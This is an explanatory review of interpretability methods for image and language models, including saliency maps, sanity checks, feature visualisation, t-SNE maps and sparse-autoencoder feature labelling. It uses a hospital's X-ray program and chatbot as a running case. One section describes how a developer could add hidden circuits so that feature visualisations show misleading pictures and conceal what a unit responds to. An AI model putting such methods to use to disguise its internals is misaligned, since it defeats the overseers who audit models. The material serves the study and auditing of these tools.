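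Software usually scales the colours of each map separately, so that the map's largest value gets the brightest colour. Two maps with highest values of 0.8 and 0.01 will then look equally intense, and a doctor comparing two patients may mistake a negligible effect for a strong one. The colours also have no fixed meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues use red for negative values in their retina image and for positive values in their sentences. In one figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence in some panels and blue marks it in others.

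### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map that explains a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights nearest the output of a trained image classifier with random numbers and redrew the map. They continued towards the input in 17 stages, until they had erased everything the network had learned. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, for example by ranking the pixels in each map by importance and correlating the two rankings.

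The plain gradient's map changed as the model's weights were randomized, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, barely changed even when every weight was random. A developer who used either of these two methods to look for faults in a model would get nearly the same map from an untrained model.

Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that passed, which is reassuring about the brochure. But on one of their similarity measures, which compares the structure of two images, Grad-CAM scored close to the two methods that failed.

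With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible through many stages of scrambling, and the correlation between absolute values stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost at once. This happens because the method, when used with a black baseline, multiplies the gradients by the image itself, and multiplying a picture of a bird by random numbers gives a noisy picture of a bird.

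For the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, and the maps from integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. Someone who saw only those maps could have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

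Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, and found some of them strikingly similar. Such a map can look sensible whatever the model is doing.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results may have depended on the choice of images. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit on a blank background. An untrained network responds to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to it because it holds the information needed to classify the image. The two networks' saliency maps could therefore be similar and both be correct.

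They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular list. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the two photographs when the network was untrained, but only the espresso after training. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, therefore passed this one. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model.

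Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test favors random noise because it gives better scores to maps that change more. They prove that uncorrelated maps get close to the best possible score on the structural measure. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well. By the same logic, Grad-CAM's smooth maps would be at a disadvantage.

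Binder and colleagues also point out that scrambling the layers near the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Some networks have connections that carry signals around a layer. When the researchers scrambled a single layer of such a network, the network's outputs still correlated strongly with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

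This explains why maps stayed similar when only some layers were scrambled. It can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, because no trained layers remained. Yona and Greenfeld's objection can explain that result, at least for pictures of a single centred object.

The most awkward finding for the original scrambling test is that a different test ranked the methods in almost the reverse order. Binder and colleagues covered the regions that each map ranked highest with a blurred copy of the image and measured how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. But as Sundararajan and colleagues had noted earlier, covering parts of an image may lower the output simply because the network has never seen such an image.

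*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome of these checks depends on how researchers draw the random weights, though every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomizing the weights.

Nobody in this dispute defends maps that ignore the model, but researchers disagree about what passing or failing the scrambling test proves. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier change greatly under scrambling and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees. Binder and colleagues' result makes that conclusion too strong, since random noise would also pass. The MICCAI tutorial, whose published run dates from 2026, treats scrambling as a practical first check and adds other tests. In one, students plant an artificial marker in the training images and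 measure how much of the map falls on it. That seems the sounder use of scrambling, because a method that fails needs investigating and even one that passes needs more testing.

### When methods disagree

A cautious user might run several methods and trust the results they agree on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly worked with explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

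In the interviews, these users also said they judged disagreement by which inputs came out on top, in what order and with what sign, not by the raw numbers, which have different units in different methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. If each explanation lists five inputs and two appear on both lists, feature agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. Tests of six methods on four datasets confirmed that disagreement was common with text and images as well as with tables.

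In one study, 24 data scientists with experience of explanation tools were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of explanation methods disagreeing about a single prediction. A network predicted from a patient's records that the patient had diabetes. The plain gradient ranked family history as the most important factor. SHAP ranked blood glucose first and counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour on inputs close to this patient's, both counted body mass index as evidence for it. A doctor who wanted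 to know whether the patient's weight had counted for or against the diagnosis could have got either answer, depending on the method.

Agreement between saliency methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods which obey the usual axioms, including completeness, tend to produce similar attributions. Two such methods may therefore mark the same region because they share rules, not because they measure the model independently.

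One response is to show experts the conflict. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a screen that shows three attribution methods next to the same model's decision rules, so that experts can check contradictions against their knowledge of the subject. Three specialists who tried it on data tables found it useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction. The screen may help a reader notice a conflict, but knowledge of the subject can't settle which method is faithful to the model.

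### What an attribution can't reveal

A highlighted region may not show what would happen if that region changed, though people often read it that way. The cloudiness example shows why. When there is only one input, its integrated gradients attribution must equal the score at x minus the score at the baseline, because the method satisfies completeness. The three programs below all score 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2.

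| Program | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of slightly more cloudiness |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays level | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Score goes up |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls back to 1 | 1 | Score goes down |

A reader who sees only the attribution can't tell which program produced it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is complete and linear, which means that if a program only adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method credits each input with its own effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

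Imagine a rule that uses the attribution to decide whether a program is sensitive to some pixel. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a real dependence, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports none, each for the program on which it does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that detects dependence 80% of the time can therefore raise false alarms at least 80% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The result holds for any class of models that can represent fairly simple bent lines, including neural networks. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which reliably shows the effect of small enough changes to the input, or to Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to any particular total.

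The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed the inputs slightly and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image result is limited evidence against heat maps, because the researchers tested single pixels and a doctor looks at whole patches.

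Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that admission criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. A value near zero doesn't support that conclusion.

Their alternative is to choose the question first, then test the program directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. For a question about ten pixels, such as whether the program responds to a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for one pixel. Because the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of pixels, this approach suits someone with a specific suspicion but can't produce a map of everything that matters.

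*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different inputs. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are strongly correlated, so if the company retrains its program and gets the same accuracy, the hospital shouldn't assume that the same pixels will rank highest.

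### "Why a husky?" and "why not a shih-tzu?"

Some saliency maps seem to conflict only because they explain different things. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, first released in 2025, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify the questions a map can address in two ways. A question can be about one answer ("why a husky?") or a contrast ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). It can also be about a narrow class, such as huskies, or a broad group, such as dogs. The texture of the fur might separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the program labeled the image a dog rather than a cat.

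Suppose brightening a patch of lung raises a program's scores for pneumonia and for fluid from heart failure by 0.4 each. A gradient map for "why pneumonia?" will highlight the patch. A map for "why pneumonia and not heart failure?" uses the gradient of the pneumonia score minus the heart failure score, which is zero for that patch, so it leaves the patch blank. A doctor choosing between the two diagnoses needs the second kind of map, but most software draws only the first.

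Elisha and colleagues argue that the standard tests of maps have the same gap. Those tests remove the highlighted pixels and check whether the score for one class falls. The measures they propose also track the difference between two classes' scores, or the score of a group of classes, as 10% to 90% of the pixels are removed. They applied these measures to ten methods and four network designs. Their argument implies that no map can be correct until someone has specified the question, though a method that ignores the model fails whatever the question is.

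### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Doctors are most likely to ask whether the map marks the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study of this question. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren, Adriel Saporta and their colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. They compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, with radiologists on ten findings in chest X-rays. They left out pneumonia because doctors diagnose it from symptoms and tests as well as the image.

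Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings, which gave the researchers a human score to compare with the maps' scores. One measure was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. If each outline covers 100 squares and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The other was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the most important point lay inside the reference outline.

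Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. Its overlap was still 24% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. It was least accurate on small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from its coarse grid, and it often covered several separate patches with one large blob. On two findings its overlap was better than the radiologists', so the human standard was far from perfect.

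A program can detect something well without its saliency map marking the right place. The clearest example is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The program detected them very well, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the map's overlap with the devices was only 0.16, and its most important point lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

### Small changes to the image

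An outline test leaves each X-ray unaltered. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) instead altered the images slightly and checked whether the prediction and the map changed together. A useful map should change when the prediction changes and stay the same when it doesn't. They tested seven methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain scans, and summarised the results as a correlation, where 1 is ideal.

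On the chest X-rays, the best method scored only 0.25 for changing its maps when the prediction changed and 0.12 for keeping them the same when it did not. The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without knowing how it worked. They found alterations that lowered its accuracy score by 8.6% without affecting its maps, so a hospital relying on those maps to detect a failing program would have missed the drop.

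Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so inspecting the image would not have helped much either. But the researchers were looking for alterations that caused trouble, so these figures don't measure how often maps go wrong in daily use. Ordinary differences between X-ray machines may do less harm.

### When the map misses the disease

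The hospital could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a map that misses the disease. Suppose its program did learn to recognise X-rays from the portable machine, perhaps from a label in the corner of the image. A faithful map would highlight the corner and score zero against the radiologists' outlines. A useless method that always coloured the lower lungs would score much better. Rawal and colleagues criticise image tests for rewarding maps that select the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it.

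The outline test is the right one if doctors will use the map to find disease. If the hospital wants to know what the program relies on, a mismatch between the map and the outline has at least three possible causes. The method may be unfaithful, the grid may be too coarse, or the program may have responded to something else. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate a fault in the method from a fault in the model. With support devices, for example, the program may have detected a tube from some other sign that a patient was seriously ill, or Grad-CAM may have blurred a thin line into a shapeless patch.

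The hospital can separate these explanations by experiment. It could take 100 X-rays that the program classified as pneumonia, cover the label in the corner of each one and run the program again. If the average score fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the program was using the label, and a map that highlighted the corner was right. Covering an equally large patch in an unimportant area would show how much of the fall came from the editing itself.

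## How images of a vision model's internal units are made, and what they leave out

A saliency map concerns one X-ray at a time. The brochure's feature visualisation, the cloudy picture captioned "Unit 212: fluid in the lung", is meant to show what one unit inside the program responds to in any X-ray. The company could have got a different picture from the same unit by changing settings that aren't listed in the brochure.

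### Climbing from noise

The procedure uses the same kind of gradient as the simplest saliency map, but uses it to change the image. Software fills an image with random noise, feeds it to the network and computes the gradient of unit 212's activation. It brightens the pixels where more brightness would raise the activation, darkens those where it would lower it, and repeats the process with the altered image, a method called gradient ascent. The idea of making images this way dates from 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed what became the standard version in *Feature Visualization* (2017), running 2,560 steps for most of their images.

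Without constraints, optimization fills the image with noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the unit but don't occur in real photographs. This seems to happen partly because many networks shrink the image between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the noise dominates.

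Designers therefore subtract a penalty from the activation and look for the image x that maximises the difference:

s(x) − λ × R(x)

An image of a unit can be made by finding the input x that maximises s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) measures something unwanted, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ is the weight of that penalty. Suppose the activation equals d, the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the penalty R(x) is d². For this same unit, the best image puts white next to black (d = 1) when λ = 0, has a brightness difference of 0.5 when λ = 1, and looks almost uniformly grey (d = 0.1) when λ = 5.

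Random changes to the image also suppress noise. Before each step, Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. This removes fine patterns that excite the unit only in one exact position, but keeps larger shapes. They also adjusted the image as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel, which made the pictures look much better. They couldn't tell whether this only speeds up the optimization or also changes its result.

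### How much the constraints contribute

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the penalty amounts to a hidden assumption about what images look like. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to

exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor does not depend on the unit. If R penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, that factor favours smooth images whatever the unit detects. This weakens the brochure's case, because fluid in a lung looks cloudy, but so does an over-smoothed picture of almost anything.

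Other constraints have drawbacks too. Blurring the image at every step removes genuine edges along with the noise. A learned prior, a second model trained on real images, gives the most realistic pictures, but viewers can no longer tell which details came from the network and which from the prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It starts the optimization from a picture already steered towards the feature, so some of the final image's content can come from that starting picture.

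Researchers also choose when to stop optimizing the image. For one figure, Geirhos and colleagues stopped after 6, 32 or 512 steps, depending on which image looked best. They note that this is common because there is no principled rule for when to stop.

### Activating examples

Activating examples avoid these artefacts because they are real images, but things that occur together in real images are hard to separate. If fluid usually appears in X-rays from the portable machine, the strongest examples will contain both. Olah and colleagues favour optimisation for this reason, since an image made by gradient ascent does not have to include things that merely accompany the cause.

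They still found the two methods most useful together. One unit's visualisation resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they added a term that favoured differences between several pictures, some of the pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. The activating examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But the added term can also introduce irrelevant details, including eyes.

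Both methods usually show only the strongest responses. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divides each neuron's activations into eight equal bands between zero and the maximum. One neuron's top bands contain images of things related to snow, but its lower bands, which hold far more images, contain images of dogs. Anyone who saw only the top examples would label it a snow detector.

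The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested whether neurons' weaker responses affect a network's predictions by blocking activations in different ranges. Blocking the highest range changed the predictions about as much as blocking lower ones. Looking at every range still doesn't guarantee a useful description, because some ranges got the same vague labels, such as "sky or blue", for most neurons.

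Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much different kinds of evidence help people interpret features that sparse autoencoders had found in vision models. Two such features can respond to the same parts of the same photographs even though one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. The researchers therefore also ran real images through the model, turned one feature down or up, and used a decoder to convert the altered activations back into pictures.

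They then gave GPT-5.6 Terra two new photographs, along with different combinations of evidence about a feature, and asked which photograph would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for one vision model, DINOv3.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
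| Strongest examples and altered pictures | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All examples and altered pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding images to which the feature barely responds improved the evaluator's accuracy most, by 6.7 points for birds, and requires no new technique. The altered pictures added less than two points for birds and cars, and lowered accuracy on ImageNet. They also depend on the decoder, which may add its own details. Even with all the evidence, the evaluator was wrong about a quarter of the time.

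### Making a unit display the wrong picture

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a company could choose what its visualisations depict. They began with two units in an image classifier, one that responds to feathers (F) and one that responds to doughnuts (D). They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualisation. Three further units combine these signals, with k set to some large number:

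B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Take the case where k is 100. For a photograph of a feather, the feather unit's response F might be 8, the doughnut unit's response D might be 0, and E is 1. B is then 0 and C is 8, so A responds exactly as the feather unit does. During feature visualisation, E is 0. If D is 5 and F is 2, B is 5 and C is 0, so A follows the doughnut unit. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs.

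The circuit works because noise and optimised images look so unlike photographs that E could tell them apart 99.49% of the time. The researchers shuffled all the visualisations in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier from 2014, by adding the circuit to every unit. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small change to the circuit made a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

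A second trick, which needs no classifier, uses the fact that visualisations push activations far above anything that photographs produce. The researchers added units that stay inactive until activations reach that level. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Both tricks require a dishonest developer, and an auditor who knew about a particular trick could easily detect it. In the first, the original feather and doughnut units also keep their correct pictures. But a company that wanted to hide unit 212's response to the portable machine could do something similar, and the brochure would look the same.

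### Ordinary networks

For an honest company, the more important question is whether an unaltered network processes these visualisations as it processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues took units in the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class, and fed their visualisations back into the network. If the visualisation for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

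Researchers compared the activations produced by visualisations and photographs in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

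The researchers tested whether any unusual image would score badly by using photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside the network's classes. Photographs of the same class from these collections still resembled one another much more than the visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

This is good evidence against the idea that the picture shows how the network processes photographs. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the picture contains something the unit responds to. The researchers tested only one network, and they sampled ten classes because the full comparison would have taken centuries of computing. A picture could also pass the test and still be misleading. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, the picture for a unit that detects grass might show a realistic cow on grass and pass.

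### What a maximum can't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of the method could guarantee reliable pictures. They considered whether someone could predict a unit's response to a new image if the software found the images with the highest and lowest possible activation, along with both values.

Two units could both depend on a single number x, the cloudiness of a lung, and respond with 0 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1. One might stay near 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb steeply, while the other might reach nearly 10 by x = 0.5 and rise only slightly afterwards. They have the same extremes, so they produce the same pictures, and any prediction of the response at x = 0.5 from those pictures will be wrong by about 5 or more for one of them. Guessing the midpoint, 5, does equally well without a picture.

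The theorem extends this to real networks. For any unit and any method of predicting responses from its extremes, the method's largest error is at least half the range for some unit with the same extremes. It doesn't help to know that the unit belongs to a neural network or that its response only rises with its inputs. Prediction is certain only under very strong assumptions, such as a straight-line response to a single input. A known limit on how fast the response can change may also help, if the limit is low enough. The same argument applies to a handful of activating examples, because two units can share their top five images and differ on the rest.

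The theorem covers the worst case. Its counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but nobody knows how often training produces them. People given visualisations do beat chance on an easier prediction task. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of success but still allows success on particular units.

A hypothesis doesn't need a guarantee if someone then tests it, which is why Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the pictures for exploration.

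### Newer ways to make the pictures

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used some older methods to make pictures for ImageNet classes, then ran the pictures through the same network they were made from. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, correctly classified only 21% of the pictures from a method based on that of Olah and colleagues, and 29% of those from MACO, a newer method. Changing a picture to raise its score for "candle" can evidently raise its scores for other classes even more.

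VITAL adjusts a picture until activations in chosen layers have about the same spread of values as they do for a set of real images, rather than maximising the activation. Repeated patterns produce too many high values, so the method discourages them. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of the resulting class pictures correctly, and 58 people rated them much easier to understand. For units in the middle of a network, however, the real images are the ones that activate the unit most, so the method has some of the same limits as activating examples. To reduce this, it gives less weight to activations that contribute little to the unit, such as those for the grass behind a bird.

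Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as the prior, and draw images with probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where p(x) is how natural the image is according to the diffusion model and β sets how much the unit counts. With β = 0.5, an image with activation 10 is about 7.4 times as likely to appear as an equally natural one with activation 6. The method produces a range of typical images, whereas gradient ascent produces one extreme. In a small blinded study of 100 features, four people gave its pictures an average of 2.92 out of 4 for clarity, compared with 1.92 for MACO.

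A clear picture may still misrepresent what a unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that affect the model's output. If unit 212 responded to a label in the corner of the X-ray, a prior trained on X-rays without labels would tend to leave the label out of the picture.

### Maps of activations

Pictures of single units don't show how a whole layer is organised. If a layer has 512 units, each X-ray's activations form a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP plot these points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together.

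Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain where t-SNE misleads. The program first converts distances into similarities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, the similarity of j to i is

exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all the other points. The program chooses the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, known as the perplexity. The program then moves points around the page until their similarities there, which it computes with a different formula, match the originals as closely as possible.

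σᵢ adapts to each point's surroundings, so a tight cluster and a loose one can take up similar areas on the page. A cluster's area therefore doesn't show how varied its X-rays are.

The gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map are no more reliable. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of t-SNE's formula by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 9 between them, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances about 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of 0.4%, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same map, with the same wide gap.

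Bergam and colleagues proved that such an impostor exists for any dataset, and built one from measurements of 2,638 cells. They also took 200 points at equal distances from one another and produced strikingly different maps by changing those distances by no more than about 1%. In another test, adding a single point at the centre of the data destroyed the separation between two real clusters. t-SNE also can't place one point very far from all the others, and in practice it often draws an outlier inside a cluster, so an unusual patient could look typical.

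Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays clusters if they are separated well enough, and the impostors keep the original order of near and far neighbours. The map is therefore a reasonable place to look for groups but poor evidence of how distinct they are. The new proofs cover only t-SNE, though Bergam and colleagues cite research on cell data that found serious distortions in UMAP maps too.

Görgün and colleagues use a t-SNE map to argue that one older method's pictures lie far from any real photograph. Distances on a t-SNE map can't establish this, so their classification results are much better evidence.

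### The activation atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) combined a map of activations with feature visualisation. The researchers ran a million photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used UMAP to arrange the million points in two dimensions and laid a grid over them. They then averaged the activations in each cell, used optimisation to make a picture of each average, and labelled the picture with the class that the average most supported. In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner, followed by fur, feet, sand and water.

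Every stage of making an atlas can mislead. If half the points in a cell have activations (4, 0) and half have (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), which none of the photographs produced. A coarser grid averages more points together, and different UMAP settings place different points near each other. The optimisation that turns each average into an image then adds the usual constraints. Similar features appear in unrelated places in different layers' atlases, and Carter and colleagues warn that comparing the atlases of two slightly different models reveals little. They traced paths across the page along which fruit or people seem to increase in number, but don't know what these paths correspond to in the original activation space.

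The atlas nevertheless led to a hypothesis that few people would have thought of. In a view comparing grey whales with great white sharks, one picture looked like a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues guessed that the network used one detector for both, so they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's classification changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

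The researchers then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and compared them with patches of random noise. The chosen patches changed the model's answer to the class the researchers had predicted about two times in five, or about half the time when they picked the best corner and size for each photograph. Patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably, and many comparisons in the atlas suggested no patch at all. But people chose these patches by interpreting the pictures, and the experiment could have shown their interpretations to be wrong.

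### Before accepting the caption

A trained reader would ask the company for the settings used to make the cloudy picture, and for several new versions made with different starting noise, penalties and weights. If reducing the smoothing removes the cloudiness, the caption has lost its main evidence.

The reader would also want uncaptioned pictures of other units and of random directions in the same layer. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often look meaningful too, though less often than single units. If radiologists saw lung disease as readily in those pictures, their seeing it in unit 212 would be little evidence that the unit detects it.

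The example X-rays shown for a unit should come from its whole range of responses, with the number of X-rays in each band. They should also include X-rays that show fluid but to which the unit does not respond. To check a map, the reader would rerun the program that made it with other settings and compare any gap with the original distances.

The hospital would then need to test the caption with a version of the baseball experiment. It could add a realistic patch of fluid to X-rays of clear lungs and record unit 212's activation, then repeat this with an equally large patch of noise and with the edge of a shoulder blade. The hospital would need access to the program's activations, which a brochure can't provide.

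## How a language model's internal features are displayed, labelled and scored

The hospital's chatbot runs on a language model. Like the X-ray program, the model has layers, units and activations, but its input is text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of activations for each token. To find out what a unit or feature responds to, researchers mostly read passages that activate it.

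### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding features. An encoder turns a model's activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f. A decoder then turns f back into an approximation of the activations, x̂. Kim and colleagues give the standard equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. A common version of the training aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

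‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty on feature strengths, weighted by λ, which the researcher chooses. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly by giving the features strengths of 3, 4 and 0, or 0, 0 and 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty is 7λ with two active features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature. Another common design has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 32.

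Neither design rewards features for making sense to people. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that an autoencoder would score just as well in training if nobody could read any of its directions. Some features also have odd gaps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, which are covered by more specific features. Kim and colleagues warn that two features may split mathematical vocabulary between them for no clear reason. Each would look sensible by itself, so a researcher would notice the problem only by comparing them.

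### The page for one feature

Researchers usually examine a feature on a web page, such as those on the public site Neuronpedia. The page combines highlighted passages, response strengths, an automatic label and a score. Suppose the page for feature 4,310 of the chatbot's model has the label "fluid in the body", a score of 0.75 and these passages, with the most active token in bold:

| Passage | Strength |
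|---|---|
| The scan shows some **fluid** around the left lung | 8.2 |
| Doctors drained the **fluid** from her chest | 7.9 |
| Check the brake **fluid** every two years | 3.1 |
| The dancer's movements were **fluid** | 0.6 |

The top two passages support the label. The other two suggest that the feature responds to the word "fluid" in general, and more strongly in medical text. Many pages mostly show the strongest examples, so a reader may never see the passage about brake fluid.

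The passages that activate a feature may share a form of writing instead of a topic. Kim and colleagues describe one feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Someone looking only for a common subject would miss that the words in the second list are all misspelled.

Ameisen and colleagues also list the tokens that each feature makes the model more or less likely to write next. This helps in interpreting features that mainly prepare the output, because the text that activates them can vary widely.

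### Automatic labels

The current form of automatic labelling began with OpenAI's 2023 project on the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages together with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on a set of passages. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI found most of these neurons uninteresting. It also warned that a description covers only when a neuron is active, not what the neuron then does. If a neuron responds to full stops, the label "full stops" fits equally well whether the neuron prepares the model to write a capital letter or counts sentences.

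*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these descriptions by checking whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its description and no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little effect.

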